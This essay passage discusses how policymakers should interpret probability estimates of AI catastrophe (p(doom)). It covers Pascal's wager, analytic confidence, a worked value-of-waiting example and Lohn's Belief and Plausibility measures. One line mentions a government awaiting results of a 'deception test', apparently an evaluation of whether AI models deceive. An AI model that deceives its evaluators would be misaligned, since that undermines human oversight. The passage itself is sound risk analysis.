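A 10% risk of extinction is far larger than the tiny chance in Pascal's wager. People would avoid a bridge that had a 10% chance of collapsing, even though the stakes aren't infinite. Counting only people alive today, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to more than 800 million deaths on average. The Pascal objection is more relevant to f, the fraction of the risk that an action would remove. If a grant to one researcher would remove a billionth of the risk, the case for it depends on multiplying a tiny number by a huge one, even if p(doom) is 50%.

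Narayanan and Kapoor also make the objection without appealing to infinities. Even a 1% risk of a disaster that kills billions seems to justify far more spending on safety, and perhaps a halt to AI development, so they think it would be unwise to act on that estimate unless a method supports it. Their objection is a good reason to examine the figure closely and pay for research that might improve it, but it gives no reason to think the figure is too high.

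### Equal probabilities, unequal confidence

An analyst may give a candidate a 50% chance of winning because a careful study shows a tied race, or because she knows nothing about the election. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, say that the two estimates are equal but deserve different confidence. They judge confidence by how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with further study.

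Two American decisions show how much the value of waiting can matter. In 2007 the CIA was virtually certain that a site in Syria called al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. But its director, Michael Hayden, could not find the other parts of the programme and reported the conclusion with low confidence. President Bush decided not to attack. The reactor was years from producing material for a weapon, so he lost little by waiting. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team later told President Obama that Osama bin Laden was 95% likely to be living in a compound in Pakistan, while the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, said 60%. Obama had already spent months looking for better evidence. By spring 2011 his officials had run out of ways to get it, and the people in the compound might discover they were being watched, so he ordered a raid, even though this conclusion was less certain than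 the one about al-Kibar.

Friedman and Zeckhauser also tested these ideas on 223 officers and officials at the US National War College, who judged hypothetical cases such as a hostage rescue. When analysts said that more study could change their estimate, the respondents wanted to wait, whether or not the analysts disagreed. When more study would not help, the respondents were noticeably keener to wait if the analysts disagreed. This preference is hard to defend if waiting does harm, and it is a danger with AI because the sceptics and worriers of 2023 disagreed almost as much after eight weeks of argument as before.

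Narayanan and Kapoor rate estimates of AI risk poorly on evidence and on the range of opinion. A more practical question is whether new information is coming. Suppose a measure costs 80 units and removes a tenth of the risk of a 10,000-unit loss, so it breaks even if the probability of the loss is 8%. A government puts that probability at 10% and is expecting the results of the deception test described earlier, which has a 24% chance of raising its estimate to 25% and will otherwise lower it to about 5%. Acting now is worth 100 − 80, or 20 units. Waiting is worth 0.24 × (250 − 80), or about 41 units, because the government would buy the measure only if its estimate rose. It should wait unless the delay would cost more than about 21 units. For the one-unit measure, neither result would change the decision, so there is no reason to wait.

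Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a way to state how much of an estimate is ignorance. In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is one in three. But only one side in six is known to have a star, which he calls Belief, and up to four in six could have one, which he calls Plausibility. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance of the three unseen sides.

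Lohn applies this to the 25% that the worried group gave in 2023. It could mean that the evidence is complete, with 25% of it pointing to catastrophe and 75% against, or that 0.1% points to catastrophe, 0.3% points against it and the rest is unknown. The probability is 25% in both cases, but Plausibility is 25% in the first and 99.7% in the second. A minister would want to know which was meant. But if a policy is worth adopting only when the probability of catastrophe is at least 1%, the second case still leaves a choice. Belief, at 0.1%, is too low to justify the policy and Plausibility is high enough, so somebody must decide which of them should count.

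### What an estimator should disclose

Lohn suggests that when an expert gives a probability, policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the disaster will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and want governments to ignore surveys that only report researchers' combined estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already uses separate terms for how likely something is and how confident its scientists are, a practice that Beard and colleagues recommend.

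An estimator should also say how they assume people will respond to the estimate, because a forecast can change the outcome. Harford retells a story from Véliz's book *Prophecy* about Louis XI of France, who planned to execute his astrologer but first asked him to foretell his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. A high p(doom) may likewise frighten people into making AI safer and so turn out too high, while a low one may reassure them and turn out too low.

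A decision-maker needs to know what outcome and period an estimate covers, what range the estimator finds credible, and what findings would change the estimate. Hubinger's public statement gave an outcome, a period and a lower limit. Carlsmith's 2021 report also gave his reasons for each premise and a range from about 1% to about 40%, so a minister could check whether a proposed measure would be worthwhile at both ends of that range.
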